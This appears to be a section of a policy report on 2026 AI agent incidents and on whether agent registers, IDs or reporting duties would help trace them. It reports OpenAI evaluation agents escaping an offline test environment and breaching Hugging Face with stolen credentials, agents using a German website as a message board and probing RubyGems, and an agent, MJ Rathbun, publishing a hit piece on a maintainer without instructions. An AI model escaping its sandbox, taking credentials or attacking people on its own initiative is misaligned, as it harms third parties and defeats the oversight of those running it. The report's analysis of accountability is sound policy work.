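In the next case, OpenAI's involvement was hidden unintentionally. Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July 2026 without knowing whose agents were behind it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs what happened next from an OpenAI talk at a security conference. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether OpenAI had been affected. On 19 July its staff traced unexpected activity in their own systems. On 20 July they asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials, learned that it had already done so because of the attack, and realised that the agents were OpenAI's. *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced this on 21 July.

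Attribution took four days from the disclosure, and the public learned of it after five. That is fast, but there had been earlier signs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI had seen models getting out of their test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue.

A register would have done little to shorten the four days. A list of developers would have told Hugging Face whom to call, but it was already in contact with the right company on the first day, and that company didn't know the answer. A list of released models would not have helped either. According to OpenAI's technical report, the two models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company has also sold to customers, and a research model for internal use only, which was responsible for much of the activity. Even a list that included both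 would not have connected either one to the traffic Hugging Face saw.

Agent IDs would probably have failed too. The agents were in a test environment that was supposed to have no internet connection, so OpenAI would have had no reason to give them IDs. The answer was in OpenAI's own logs, and the delay was the time staff took to look there.

A short list of developers could still be useful in an emergency if those developers had a duty to search their logs. If a regulator had on 16 July required a dozen laboratories to check their logs against the details of the attack within 24 hours, OpenAI might have found the match two or three days sooner. The other eleven would have searched without finding a match, which is a small burden for an event of this kind.

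The EU learned of the breach because OpenAI told it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident had to be reported but that similar ones in future may not have to be. The Euronews article *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents insufficient and sent formal requests. The office's power to demand answers about unreleased models remains in dispute because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing.

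Two other incidents, both from May, took months to come out:

| Incident | Time until OpenAI's role was public | How it came out | Report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Five days after the victim's disclosure | OpenAI's own investigation | Yes, from OpenAI |
| A German website that agents used as a message board, May | About four months | A report published on 4 September | Accounts differ |
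| RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, May | About four months | Independent security researchers | No formal report by 18 September |

In the case of the German website, The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that the office had received an incident report from OpenAI. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published eleven days later, the company had not reported that incident. The spokesman may have meant the Hugging Face report. OpenAI's account of RubyGems is also milder than the researchers'. The company accepts that its agents used the library, for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, but says it couldn't confirm that they had looked for weaknesses to exploit.

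Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty to report "serious incidents" narrowly, and the law isn't clear about how serious an incident has to be. Outsiders uncovered the two smaller incidents, and the operator reported the one that was already in the news. An incident that neither a victim nor a researcher noticed would not be on any list, and we can't tell from these three how many such incidents there are.

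### An operator who never gave a name

In February 2026, the agent MJ Rathbun published an article attacking the volunteer software maintainer Shambaugh. Its operator meant to stay unknown. Nobody claimed responsibility for the agent while it was still active, according to The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*. The agent ran for six days after its article appeared. The operator then came forward anonymously and described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator said the agent wrote and published the article without instructions and that nobody reviewed it first.

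Shambaugh thinks this is probably true. He put the probability that the agent acted by itself at 75%, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person was pretending to be an agent at 5%. So even after the confession, the best-informed person couldn't be sure that the case belonged in an inventory of agents.

The operator was hidden from the victim, from the public and, to some extent, from the model companies. Each company presumably had an account and a payment method on file, but none saw all of the agent's work because the operator switched between them. Shambaugh couldn't tell which company's model had written the article, so he wouldn't have known which one to take to court to get the operator's name.

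GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, was the only company that could see everything the agent did on the site. Its terms already require a human to set up any machine account, provide a valid email address and accept responsibility for what the account does. In effect, this creates a small register of agents, each with a named principal. But GitHub doesn't verify who the person is, and an email address is easy to get, so the rule only weakly links an agent to the person responsible for it. A voluntary scheme such as Estonia's agent code would have made no difference either, unless GitHub refused accounts to agents without a verified principal, which it has little reason to do.

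Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account went quiet. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. He found clues to the operator's location and background but didn't publish them, because he didn't want to start a witch hunt. Most of the evidence that this person ran the agent is the confession posted on the agent's blog, which showed that its writer controlled the blog.
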